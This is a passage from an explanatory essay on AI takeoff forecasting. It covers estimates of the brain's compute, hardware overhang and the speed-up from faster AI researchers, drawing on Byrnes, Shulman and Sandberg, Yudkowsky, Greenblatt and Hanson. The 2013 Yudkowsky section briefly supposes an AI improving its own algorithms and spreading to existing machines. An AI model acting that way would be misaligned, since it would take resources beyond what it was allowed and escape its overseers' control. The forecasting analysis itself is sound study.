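Byrnes lowered Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate by using the low figures for synapses and signals, allowing one FLOP per signal, and then dividing by another large factor because engineers need not copy the brain's machinery. He illustrated this last step with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 MHz. A perfectly faithful emulator struggled to keep up on a 3 GHz computer, a thousand times as fast, but emulators that were good enough to play the games ran well on 25 MHz computers in the 1990s. He concluded that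 10^14 FLOP/s was a very conservative upper bound for human-level AI.

That is close to the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s of the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. Byrnes gave a 75% probability that one gaming computer with this card could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once engineers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. The median estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus at the time was much higher, at 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, for a similar question that set a lower standard of ability.

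A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that graphics chips reach their advertised speeds only when they multiply dense blocks of numbers. Few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, so a chip that imitates them spends most of its time multiplying zeros. He estimated the requirement at about 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. The objection matters less if an engineer can find an algorithm that suits the chip, as Byrnes expects, but nobody has found one yet.

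Memory speed and size are also limits. Graphics chips of 2022 could do up to 10^15 simple operations a second but could fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second from memory. Byrnes argued that this memory speed was plenty, because an adult brain stores perhaps 10 gigabytes of information and a chip could read all of it a hundred times a second. In June 2024 he withdrew the 10-gigabyte estimate after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books, and said he was more comfortable with 100 gigabytes as a limit. That much would not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed, and a chip could read it only ten times a second, but he kept his headline probabilities.

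### Thirty years of thinking on today's chips

A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years (about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds), by which time a person can have learned a language, gone to university and made a scientific discovery. A 2022-generation data-centre chip running at its peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s would also take thirty years to do that much calculation, and a thousand of them would take eleven days.

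OpenAI trained GPT-4, mostly during 2022, with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twenty times the figure for the thirty-year life. The largest training runs since then have used more. The table shows how much the comparison depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power.

| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Thirty years of activity (FLOP) | 2022 chips needed to keep pace | GPT-4's training run, in thirty-year lives |
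|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | a hundredth of one | about 2,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 1 | about 20 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 100 | about a fifth |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 1 million | about a fifty-thousandth |

In the first three rows, which cover the range Carlsmith found most plausible, a large data centre with the right software could run at least hundreds of human-speed minds. Even in the third row, one mind needs only a hundred chips. Existing hardware is therefore sufficient to run a human-level mind across most of the range of uncertainty about the brain. If a few chips can run one such mind, a large cluster could run a faster one or thousands of copies, whose combined output would be superhuman even if no single copy were cleverer than a person.

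GPT-4 could not do everything a thirty-year-old can, even though its training used twenty lifetimes' worth of computation. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that thirty years of brain activity takes 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, and notes that networks trained with that much computation already capture much, but not all, of human intelligence. It attributes part of the gap to memory bandwidth, which on graphics chips is 100 to 1,000 times lower than computing speed, and predicts that human-level AI will take about as much training compute as GPT-4. Someone who thinks insight is the limit would answer that the brain must use a better algorithm, because it does more with less computation.

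### If the software arrives last

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a forecast by Moravec and others that affordable hardware would match the brain within a few decades and the software would follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. Carl Shulman worked at the institute that is now MIRI, and Anders Sandberg was a researcher at Oxford. Sandberg summarised their talk in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

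Shulman and Sandberg thought critics were right to attack the step from more hardware to better software. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. They suggested that progress must wait for rare ideas and for experiments that researchers have to do in order. Sandberg wrote that ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot beat one thousand working for ten.

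How abrupt the takeoff is depends on whether hardware or software was the last obstacle. If hardware was the limit, the first human-level AI will run on about the biggest machine its makers can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies, and its growth will be limited by the supply of new hardware. If software was the limit, hardware will have kept improving in the meantime, so the makers can run many copies, or fast ones, on existing machines as soon as the program works. Salamon (2011), a colleague of Shulman's, made the same point about speed.

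If computing per dollar doubles every two years, a budget just large enough to run one human-level mind could run 32 copies ten years later and about a thousand after twenty, so the overhang grows the longer the software takes to arrive. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, and pessimists a late and very sharp one. He found it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

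Machine learning has complicated the first half of this argument. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that the first human-level AI would need nearly the whole machine to run. But developers now train an AI before they use it, and training takes far more computing than running. If a cluster delivered GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, it ran at about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for 2,300 minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each. A project that reaches human-level AI by using a lot of computing for training would therefore be able to run many copies on the first day, even if the software arrived without delay.

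The second half also has a weakness, because if research cannot go much faster with ten times as many people, it cannot go much faster with ten times as many copies of an AI. Developers would have to use the spare hardware to run the AI faster, which helps when each idea depends on the one before but not with experiments that take a fixed time.

Sandberg thought a late takeoff would be dangerous because few people would be ready for it. He mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, and asked who would want to. He also suggested speeding up brain emulation, because its progress seemed to depend more on hardware. Emulation could have a hardware overhang too, if the neuroscience turned out to be the slow part.

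### Cheap to run, expensive to find

Even if a computer could run a mind, someone would still have to create that mind. Carlsmith pointed out that training an AI to do a task takes much more computation than running it afterwards. One image-recognition network used about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. He wrote that training turns computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to make. On this account, hardware and insight are partly interchangeable, so people can mistake a shortage of chips for a shortage of ideas.

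The largest number supporting this objection comes from human evolution. Suppose, for illustration, that ten thousand human ancestors were alive at any one time over the past two million years, each with a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s. Their brains would have done about 6 × 10^32 FLOP, some thirty million times GPT-4's training run, and animal brains had already been evolving for hundreds of millions of years before that. If finding a brain's algorithm takes anything like this much computation, the spare computing in existing data centres is irrelevant.

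McCarthy wrote in 1976 that evolution cannot reach every possible design and only recently produced people, who can make improvements by design. A programmer can reject a bad idea without testing it over ten thousand lifetimes. Byrnes adds that the brain's algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, which is rather small. Both points suggest that finding the algorithm could take much less computation than evolution did. How much less is still unknown, because even a short algorithm can take a great deal of work to find.

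The board game Go provides evidence for both sides. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing about five million games against itself, and a bigger version played 29 million. A person who plays ten games a day for thirty years plays about 110,000. Humans evidently learn from far less experience, so a better learning algorithm than DeepMind's exists. But DeepMind surpassed every human player without that algorithm, by using more computing.

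The same contrast appears in learning. Raising a competent engineer takes about twenty times as much brain activity as a year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the equivalent ratio for AI, training compared with a year of running, at "several hundred million". Byrnes was mostly untroubled by the difference, since he thought different algorithms could simply have different ratios. He also relayed Shulman's explanation that a brain as large as ours would ideally learn for millions of years, but people die first. If Shulman is right, the small amount of training humans get is not evidence that the brain uses a better method. Byrnes thought this explanation was probably partly true but doubted that it accounted for most of the gap.

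### Byrnes's small team

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the fullest recent case that finding the algorithm could also take few resources. Byrnes believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, although none of these has much to do with life on the African savannah. Because nobody knows how the cortex works, he argues, at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

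Byrnes expects this algorithm to need about a thousand times less training compute than developers were using for language models in 2022, and guesses that something like one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. A thousandth of GPT-4's training run is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take one RTX 4090 about seven and a half years, or ten data-centre chips about three weeks. Byrnes says that researchers would use around ten such chips and finish in a couple of weeks, which is close to the three-week figure. He also says that a single gaming card might take "many months", which implies a training run about eight times smaller still.

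He also expects that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will need very little further research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, to far exceed people at nearly everything. This might take two years or less, in a world much like today's, and would not require the AI to improve itself. He reasons that language models become useful long before they reach the limits of human knowledge because they get their early ability by imitating human text. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, and he thinks that any AI able to reach human understanding that way would keep improving.

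One commenter under the post accepted that a new kind of AI might appear but argued that a less efficient version would come first. He thought early versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match the best experts, and that somebody would build them on a very large cluster. He expected a company to use such a cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He noted that language models also have a simple core, which a thirty-page guide could explain, but still took many years to develop.

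Byrnes had already written that something must hold the new AI back if it is to improve slowly, and that he could not see what. The commenter answered that the obstacle would be the ordinary work of making an inefficient algorithm efficient. That seems likelier to me, since the first version of a new method is rarely efficient, and large clusters are now available to anyone who needs to make up for that with scale. Byrnes's strongest reply, from his 2023 post, is that people experiment far more on small computers than on enormous ones, so a small group might find the method first and improve it with the hardware they had.

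Other readers disputed the timing. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one, and saw no reason to expect it to in the next five or ten years. Another reply was that large training runs have only recently become cheap enough for ordinary researchers. This supports Byrnes's forecast of 5 to 25 years, but for Moravec's reason, that a field finds its ideas when it can afford to try them.

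### Old abilities on smaller machines

Some abilities have moved to much smaller computers. In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo cited OpenAI's finding that better algorithms brought a 44-fold improvement over seven years. By 2025, one gaming card could run freely available language models that did better on standard tests than GPT-3, which had needed several data-centre chips in 2020.

Byrnes's rough comparison suggests that GPT-3 already used less computation per step than the human brain. Processing one word forwards and backwards through the model takes perhaps 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If the whole cortex runs at Byrnes's estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it does similar work, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain uses about ten times as much per thought. The comparison is loose, since a thought and a word are hardly the same unit, but it makes it harder to attribute the gap between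 GPT-3 and people to the computation used in each step.

The small models reached that level with help from larger ones. Machine learning engineers generally get better results by training a large network and compressing what it has learned into a small one than by training the small one from the start. Byrnes himself mentions this and suggests that a learner needs room to keep track of many hypotheses, nearly all of them false, and can discard most of that afterwards. If so, learning a skill takes more hardware than using it, and a gaming card that can eventually run a skill may not be powerful enough to learn it in the first place.

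In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, Byrnes argued that the usual account of language models getting steadily cheaper through many small improvements is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he thinks the trend comes from the models' reliance on data and compute and would not apply to a brain-like AI. He may be right, but if so, he cannot use the shrinking of language models as evidence for his own forecast. Large machines could play chess and write fluently before small ones could, whereas he predicts that a few people will reach an ability on a handful of chips before anyone with a data centre does.

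## Would faster researchers speed up Moore's law?

Human engineers sustained Moore's law without their brains getting any faster. If AIs or emulated people did this work and thought faster than humans, chips might improve faster too, and the better chips would let them think faster still. Yudkowsky considered Moore's law a misleading guide to when AI would arrive, but he used it in several thought experiments about this feedback. His answers ranged from almost no effect to infinite speed within three years.

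### Engineers a million times faster

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) objected to graphs in which the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended Moore's law past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Machines would presumably be designing the chips by then, yet Kurzweil's curve kept the same slope as when human engineers designed them. Yudkowsky thought progress ought to speed up if better minds running a million times as fast replaced the engineers. He would not say by how much, or whether growth would still be exponential, since computing power might shoot up to its physical limits and stop there.

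Yudkowsky put this question to Kurzweil in person in 2001. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was exactly what would keep Moore's law going, and seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machines became better at improving them. When Yudkowsky retold the exchange in 2013, he said it would be unfair to hold Kurzweil to an improvised answer. He thought the suggestion relied on a coincidence, because chips would have to become much harder to improve just when AIs started improving them.

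A mind that runs a million times as fast as a human does eighteen months' thinking in 47 seconds. If engineers thought that fast, it would be a large coincidence for chips to go on doubling every eighteen months, because each engineer would need 1.5 million years of thinking per doubling, up from a year and a half shortly before. Yudkowsky saw no physical obstacle to such speeds, since signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light and each operation gives off about a million times as much heat as physics requires.

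Yudkowsky drew the general principle from the economist Robert Lucas, who in 1976 explained why a well-known trade-off between inflation and unemployment had broken down. Economists had observed the trade-off while the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect higher prices, and the old relationship shifted. Yudkowsky thought that the curve for transistors likewise depends on who is making them. He also gave the opposing argument, that anyone can count transistors but nobody has measured the "difficulty" or "knowledge" he wanted to use to explain the curve.

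The million-fold example is a strong argument that progress would speed up, but it doesn't show by how much, because the 47 seconds cover only the time researchers spend thinking.

### Intel with computers from 1998 or 2018

Tim Tyler, who often commented on the 2008 posts, kept pointing out that chip engineers use computers, so Moore's law already feeds on itself. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed testing how strong this feedback is by imagining that Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, ten years out of date, or that they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, which they could use but learn nothing from.

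Yudkowsky expected that giving Intel's engineers older or newer computers would make little difference. Chips might double every nineteen months with the older computers and every seventeen with the newer ones, instead of every eighteen. He doubted that a lack of computing power held the engineers back, and guessed that Intel spent far less on computing than on salaries and factories. But he didn't work at Intel, and he invited anyone who did to correct him.

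A commenter called Jed answered him. Jed had spent two years in Intel's process engineering group, which works out how to manufacture smaller circuits. He wrote that more computing power led to faster progress, and that the relationship was probably close to linear. Circuits behave differently when they shrink, so engineers depended on simulations to get a design working at a smaller size. Intel could not simply buy more processors to make up for slow ones, because few programmers could write software that ran well on many processors at once.

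When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Jed guessed that with computers from ten years ahead, Intel would get through each design cycle hundreds of times faster. He cautiously assumed that developing new manufacturing processes would not speed up at all, since much of that work is physical experiments. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so extra computing would not directly raise that number. Jed expected Intel to use the extra computing to try much more radical designs.

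On Jed's cautious assumption, Yudkowsky could be right that transistor counts would rise at nearly the same rate and still badly underestimate how much chips would improve. Yudkowsky replied that he'd had no idea Intel relied so heavily on physics simulations.

Jed added that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex. Each generation of computers was roughly what engineers needed to design the next one on schedule. Strong feedback can therefore exist without acceleration, so a steady historical curve does not show that the feedback is weak.

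Tyler thought that looking only inside Intel missed most of the effect. People all over the world use Intel's chips to write design software, make monitors and publish information, and Intel's engineers then use the results. Yudkowsky's experiment could not detect this loop, because testing it would require returning everyone's computers to 1998 levels.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

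In his next and most extreme thought experiment, Yudkowsky supposed that the chip researchers were software running on the chips their own factories made. The rest of the population, who bought the chips and paid for the next factory, were software too. The researchers also had robotic hands and sensors that improved at the same rate as the chips. He said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic" and used it only to show what strong feedback does to a growth curve.

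Let *t* be calendar time, *y* the total time that researchers have spent thinking and experimenting, and *s* the speed of computers. Moore's law says that speed grows exponentially, but for human researchers calendar time and research time pass at the same rate, so the historical record cannot show which of the two matters. Yudkowsky assumed that it was research time:

s = e^y

For people, *y* = *t*. For researchers running on their own chips, research time passes faster as the chips get faster:

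dy/dt = s = e^y

Moving the *y* terms to one side gives e^(−y) dy = dt, and integrating both sides gives −e^(−y) = t − C, where *C* is a constant. Therefore:

y = −ln(C − t)

s = 1/(C − t)

As *t* approaches *C*, computing speed goes to infinity.

This is easier to see one doubling at a time. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next 18 months of research take 9 calendar months, the next 4.5, and so on. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … never exceeds 36 months. The equation reaches infinity sooner, after about 26 months (18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), because its researchers speed up continuously instead of only after each doubling.

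Real computers cannot become infinitely fast, and Yudkowsky considered what would happen if hardware stopped improving for a while. Suppose that human researchers would have made no progress from 2020 to 2030 and then had a breakthrough. The software researchers would also need ten years of research to get past the obstacle, but if they were running a hundred times as fast as people by then, the delay would last 37 days.

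He then applied the test he had used for Intel to the software researchers. Faster computers had barely helped Intel's human engineers. But if the software researchers received chips from six doublings ahead, with no new knowledge, they would immediately run 64 times as fast and make progress 64 times as fast.

Yudkowsky thought the scenario left out the most interesting part of an intelligence explosion, because it made minds faster without making them smarter. He wrote that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their genes, but a chimpanzee cannot do in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five. Hanson thought the scenario left out much more, including the usual parts of even the simplest economic growth models. Yudkowsky agreed that feeding a process's output back into it need not produce an explosion. He wrote that if the output stays flat, the process can be stuck for a billion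 years.

### When chips get harder to improve

The 36-month result depends on each doubling taking the same amount of research. Suppose instead that each one takes twice as much as the last. Researchers who always think at the same speed would need 18 months, then 36, then 72. Researchers running on the chips they design would think twice as fast after each doubling, which would exactly cancel the extra work. Every doubling would take 18 calendar months, and growth would remain exponential. Kurzweil seemed to have this coincidence in mind.

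Yudkowsky answered that if each improvement in chips had been this much harder than the last, human engineers would not have managed exponential progress. But that follows only if the number of engineers stayed the same, and he himself thought that Intel probably added researchers at about the pace it needed to keep up.

The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over the roughly twenty doublings in between, each took on average about 15% more research than the one before.

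So chips did get harder to improve, but far less than the 100% per doubling that would keep growth steady in Yudkowsky's model. With a 15% increase, a fixed group of researchers running on their own chips would take 18 months for the first doubling, about 10 for the second and 6 for the third. They would reach infinite speed after about 42 months instead of 36. The 15% figure may be too high. Large teams duplicate work, so 18 times as many researchers probably do less than 18 times as much useful research, and the problems may have become harder more slowly than the headcount suggests.

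Physical work is a much bigger obstacle. Suppose that half of the original 18 months goes to work that faster thinking cannot speed up, such as building and adjusting factory equipment. The first doubling still takes 18 months. The second takes 13.5 months, with 9 for physical work and 4.5 for thinking, and the third takes about 11.3. No doubling can take less than 9 months, however fast the researchers become.

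| Doubling | Equal research each time | 15% more research each time | Twice the research each time | Half of the work physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 9 | 10.4 | 18 | 13.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 6 | 18 | 11.3 |
| Fourth | 2.3 | 3.4 | 18 | 10.1 |
| In the long run | Infinite speed after 36 months | Infinite speed after about 42 months | 18 months each, indefinitely | Close to 9 months each |

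Faster researchers would speed up Moore's law, but the size of the effect depends mostly on the share of the work that has to happen at the speed of machines and materials. If half of the work is physical, even engineers who think a million times as fast can only halve the doubling time. If a tenth of it is, they can cut the doubling time to 1.8 months. In his simple model, Yudkowsky set the physical share at zero by assuming that the researchers' hands and sensors improved as fast as the chips, but he wrote that if the hands and sensors were the limit, the equation should use their rate of improvement instead.

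### Laboratories that close at night

In the "Returns on Speed" section of his 2013 report, Yudkowsky argued that the main difference between the eleventh and twenty-first centuries is time, meaning the chance for discoveries to follow one another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. For the same reason, he thought, Intel had not hired twice as many researchers to get new chips twice as fast. He inferred that Intel expected its best future discoveries to depend on its current ones. Carl Shulman, who read a draft, suggested that Intel might also be waiting to build on discoveries made elsewhere.

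A 2013 processor could carry out about 10^14 sequential steps in a day. If people had talked nonstop for the past 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10^12 remarks. Each step is far simpler than a remark, but Yudkowsky took the comparison as a sign of how poorly people use computers.

He considered two objections to the idea that an AI would therefore race through centuries of research. One was that the first capable AI might be slow even on a large share of the world's computers, and hard to speed up without new chips. He could not rule this out, but noted that an AI that needed so much hardware because of poor algorithms would also have the most to gain from better ones. The other was that fast thinking might be useless without fast instruments. If astronomers thought twice as fast, he wrote, they would probably just be twice as frustrated about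 getting telescope time. Theoretical mathematicians, by contrast, are limited almost entirely by their own thinking.

Yudkowsky judged where most research falls between astronomy and mathematics by whether laboratories close overnight. Physicists schedule every minute on a particle accelerator and would not shut one down to sleep. Most laboratories do close overnight, so he concluded that most fields are limited by their researchers rather than their equipment.

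Scientists who read the report questioned his premise. One said that in his experience many laboratories run all night, and researchers take shifts looking after the equipment. Another had spent about three months designing and building an experiment and almost a year collecting data around the clock. A third used to start his program in the afternoon and come back the next morning for the results, so his progress on his thesis depended largely on the speed of his computer. The argument's defenders replied that someone who watches equipment overnight is working as a technician, and that faster thinking would probably help even these laboratories up to a point.

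The anecdotes do not show how many laboratories close at night. Even where one does, the idle hours are evidence only for a modest speed-up. Researchers who never slept could use the equipment for 24 hours a day instead of 8, a factor of three. A thousandfold speed-up would be possible only if they needed far fewer experiments or could quickly build better equipment.

Yudkowsky suggested that if slow instruments became the bottleneck, people would invest in faster ones, which they have had little reason to do while human brains were even slower. He also thought a superintelligence could learn much more from existing data than people do. He admitted that building instruments takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, so an AI might still spend part of its rise waiting for experiments.

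By 2013 he had also lost interest in the feedback from chips to researchers. At seventeen he used to ask what would happen to Moore's law when computers did the research. He now thought Moore's law would play little part in an intelligence explosion, because he expected an AI to improve its algorithms and spread to existing machines instead. This is a reasonable response to the physical limits, since programmers can test a new algorithm without building a factory.

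### SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp

More recent arguments about faster researchers have also shifted from chips to software. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, assisted by the forecaster Eli Lifland, asked in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* how much faster AI companies would improve their algorithms if AIs did all the research. They first considered the opposite case, a company whose researchers are much slower than today's.

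They compared three imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. All three have the same total computing, but SlowCorp has much less time and fewer people than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has much more time and many more people. The unit of computing is a year's use of an H100, a common data-centre chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
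| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | All like the median at a leading AI company | A few of the best, many ordinary hires | All like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. The number of chips varies only to keep total compute the same, and Greenblatt told readers to ignore any practical problems with using 500 million chips for a week or 200,000 chips for 50 years.

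He guessed that SlowCorp would achieve at most a tenth of NormalCorp's yearly progress. He argued that if losing that much labour makes a company ten times slower, gaining a similar amount should make it about ten times faster. AutomatedCorp should therefore progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess was twenty times. Anyone who thinks faster researchers would barely help has to explain why slower ones would reduce progress so much.

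Greenblatt multiplied staff by 50 on the way up but divided it by only 5 on the way down, to allow for duplicated work in large organisations. He treated both changes as worth roughly a factor of three in useful labour, which makes about 150 when combined with the 50-fold change in time. If 150 times as much labour gives a tenfold speed-up, then progress rises with roughly the square root of labour, ignoring researcher quality and holding computing constant, so his estimate already includes steep diminishing returns.

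The hard part is justifying the symmetry between slowing researchers down and speeding them up. Greenblatt considered the possibility that AI companies already have about the right balance of researchers and computing, so that extra researchers would be nearly useless. He compared this to growing wheat, which needs both land and water. A farmer with a hundredth of the water would grow much less, but one with a hundred times the water would hardly grow more. Greenblatt doubted that AI research is so narrowly balanced, because the computing available to AI researchers had grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without any sign of it. He also imagined aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do and might suspect that researchers as fast as humans would be a waste. He argued that without some special reason to think returns run out at exactly human speed, we have no more reason than the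 aliens to believe that faster researchers would be a waste.

Many commenters under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* were unconvinced. One argued that Greenblatt had misdescribed the rival view, which is that what matters is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, and that this number had not grown since 2012. Another expected a large group of AIs to have the same twenty insights fifty times over, and preferred the tenfold estimate to the twentyfold one. Greenblatt answered that even with a severe penalty for working in parallel, 50 times as many workers would be worth about five times as much, and that the AIs would also be 50 times as fast.

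One commenter argued that SlowCorp not only has less labour but would also have to use methods designed for a very different balance of people and chips. It has 625,000 chips per researcher and cannot complete an ordinary large training run, because those take longer than a week. If the whole field had developed under these conditions, researchers would have learned to finish training in a day and would have automated much of their routine testing. SlowCorp would then still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less.

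SlowCorp is slow partly because it lacks labour and partly because the change was sudden. AutomatedCorp would benefit from extra labour but not from getting it suddenly, so this objection weakens the tenfold figure. There is still a good argument that faster researchers would help substantially, but no reliable way to say how much. The commenter tried to picture a SlowCorp that had always had its constraints, to see what it would imply for AutomatedCorp, but had no idea what such a world would look like.

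## How fast would an economy of brain emulations grow?

AutomatedCorp is a single company, but Hanson has spent three decades on a wider version of the question, in which software does nearly all the work in the economy. His software workers are brain emulations, or ems, which are computer models of particular human brains that behave as those people would. He called them uploads in 1994 and bots in 2008.

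In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that nobody would soon work out how to program human-level intelligence. After nine years of AI research, it seemed to him among the hardest design problems people face. But engineers can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding what it does, as long as they understand the language it is written in. For a brain, that language is the behaviour of small parts such as synapses and cells. Engineers could therefore make an em by copying a mind, without the missing insight into how minds work.

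### Scanners, cell models and computers

In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) told a conference on the future of AI that an emulation project needs three technologies: a scanner that can record a whole brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, a model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes in its own state, and a large, fast, parallel computer. Engineers would fit a model to every cell in the scan and connect the models as the cells were connected, and the result should respond as the original brain did. Sandberg added in a 2014 forecasting model that some project must have the money to buy enough computing power.

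The order in which the technologies arrive affects how sudden the change is. If the scans and cell models are ready and only the computers are too weak, the first em will be very expensive to run, and its price will fall at the computer industry's usual pace. James Miller described this case on Overcoming Bias in November 2008. He imagined a first em that runs on billions of dollars' worth of hardware and takes ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. A group with $300 million could run it by renting about $3 billion of computers for a thousand off-peak hours. Everyone would then have years of warning before ems were cheap enough to take anyone's job. Miller doubted that this would make the transition safe, because he expected the American and Chinese militaries to race each other during those years.

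If cell models are the last required technology to arrive, there is a hardware overhang, and the first em that works can immediately run in many copies or at high speed. Hanson argued that political delay would have a similar effect, because computers would keep improving while governments held up emulation. He wanted to speed up the research because a later transition would probably be more sudden. Outsiders might also get little warning, because a nearly correct cell model does not produce a nearly useful worker. Hanson expected early failed emulations to go mad from faults such as badly modelled hormones.

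Hanson's forecast was closer to the sudden case. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he expected computers and scanners to be good enough within a few decades and thought the cell models might well take longer.

### A growth model with software workers

A worker in this economy is a program plus the computer that runs it, so cheaper computers mean more workers. In Hanson's example, an emulated contract lawyer may let somebody pay to copy her if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy could also borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its wages. Copies compete with each other for work, so even if only a few lawyers agree to be copied, wages in the trade soon fall to about the lowest that any of them will accept.

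In 1998 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put software workers into a standard model of economic growth:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With α = 0.25, for example, 1% more labour gives about 0.25% more output.

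Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. While such machines cost too much, nobody builds them, and labour grows only as fast as the population. Once they are cheap enough, investors build them until they earn no more than other computers do. In steady growth, output then rises each year by

g = (a + α·n + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

where *a* is the yearly improvement in general technology, *n* is the growth of the human population and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall. When machines take over human jobs, their labour behaves like computer capital. The 0.25 that belonged to α moves to γ, and α drops to zero.

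Hanson set β at 0.5, *a* at 1% and *n* at 1.5%, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 35%.

| | People do the jobs | Machines do the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| α (human labour) | 0.25 | 0 |
| γ (computers) | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Top of the fraction | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| Bottom of the fraction | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

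The top of the fraction grows fivefold because the input that gets cheaper fastest now accounts for most of production. The bottom halves because the economy can use its extra output to make more workers, which it cannot do when every worker takes twenty years to raise.

Most of the acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If prices stopped falling, the formula would give the software economy a growth rate of 1% divided by 0.23, or 4.3% a year, no faster than the human economy it replaced. Growth in this model is therefore limited by hardware. An economy of ems needs no further insight into intelligence to keep growing, but its growth slows if progress in the chip industry slows.

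The 18-month doubling time also depends on the exponents, which add up to 0.77 in the table, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. When Hanson raised the exponents by a fifth, and adjusted general technology so that the human economy grew at its old rate, the new doubling time fell below six months. If people kept a fifth of their old share of the work, perhaps because customers like being served by a human, the doubling time rose to 27 months. He called his estimates conservative, mainly because technology in the model does not improve faster when the economy grows faster. But the model also assumes that new computers and factories appear the instant somebody pays for them, which speeds up growth in the model, since a real chip factory takes years to build.

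Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience, so that producing more makes production cheaper. He chose its parameters to match the familiar 16-year doubling time. Shifting 0.009 of the labour exponent from people to machines then cut the doubling time to 13 months, and shifting 0.01 made growth speed up without limit. A model this sensitive to a difference of 0.001 cannot support a forecast, and Hanson went back to the version with fixed rates of progress.

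The 1998 paper also mentions Hanson's separate projection from past growth, which gave 2025 as the median year for a switch to a doubling time of one or two years. People who thought hardware was the limit often favoured that date, because cheap computers were due to match the brain around then. On Carlsmith's central estimate, chips did match the brain in time, but the world economy grew by only about 3% in 2025. Hanson had warned that the projection was very uncertain, and a median leaves half the probability for later years. Still, the slow growth counts against the idea that brain-scale hardware is enough to bring the transition.

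### From eighteen months to a few weeks

Hanson's later forecasts give doubling times much shorter than 18 months, and they use different methods. The IEEE Spectrum article estimates that the forager population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population every 900 years and industrial output every 15 years. The change to farming raised the growth rate about 250-fold, and the change to industry raised it about 60-fold. Hanson expected another jump of this size, so he forecast a doubling time of a week to a month. However, dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of about three weeks to three months, which is still far shorter than the 1998 model allows.

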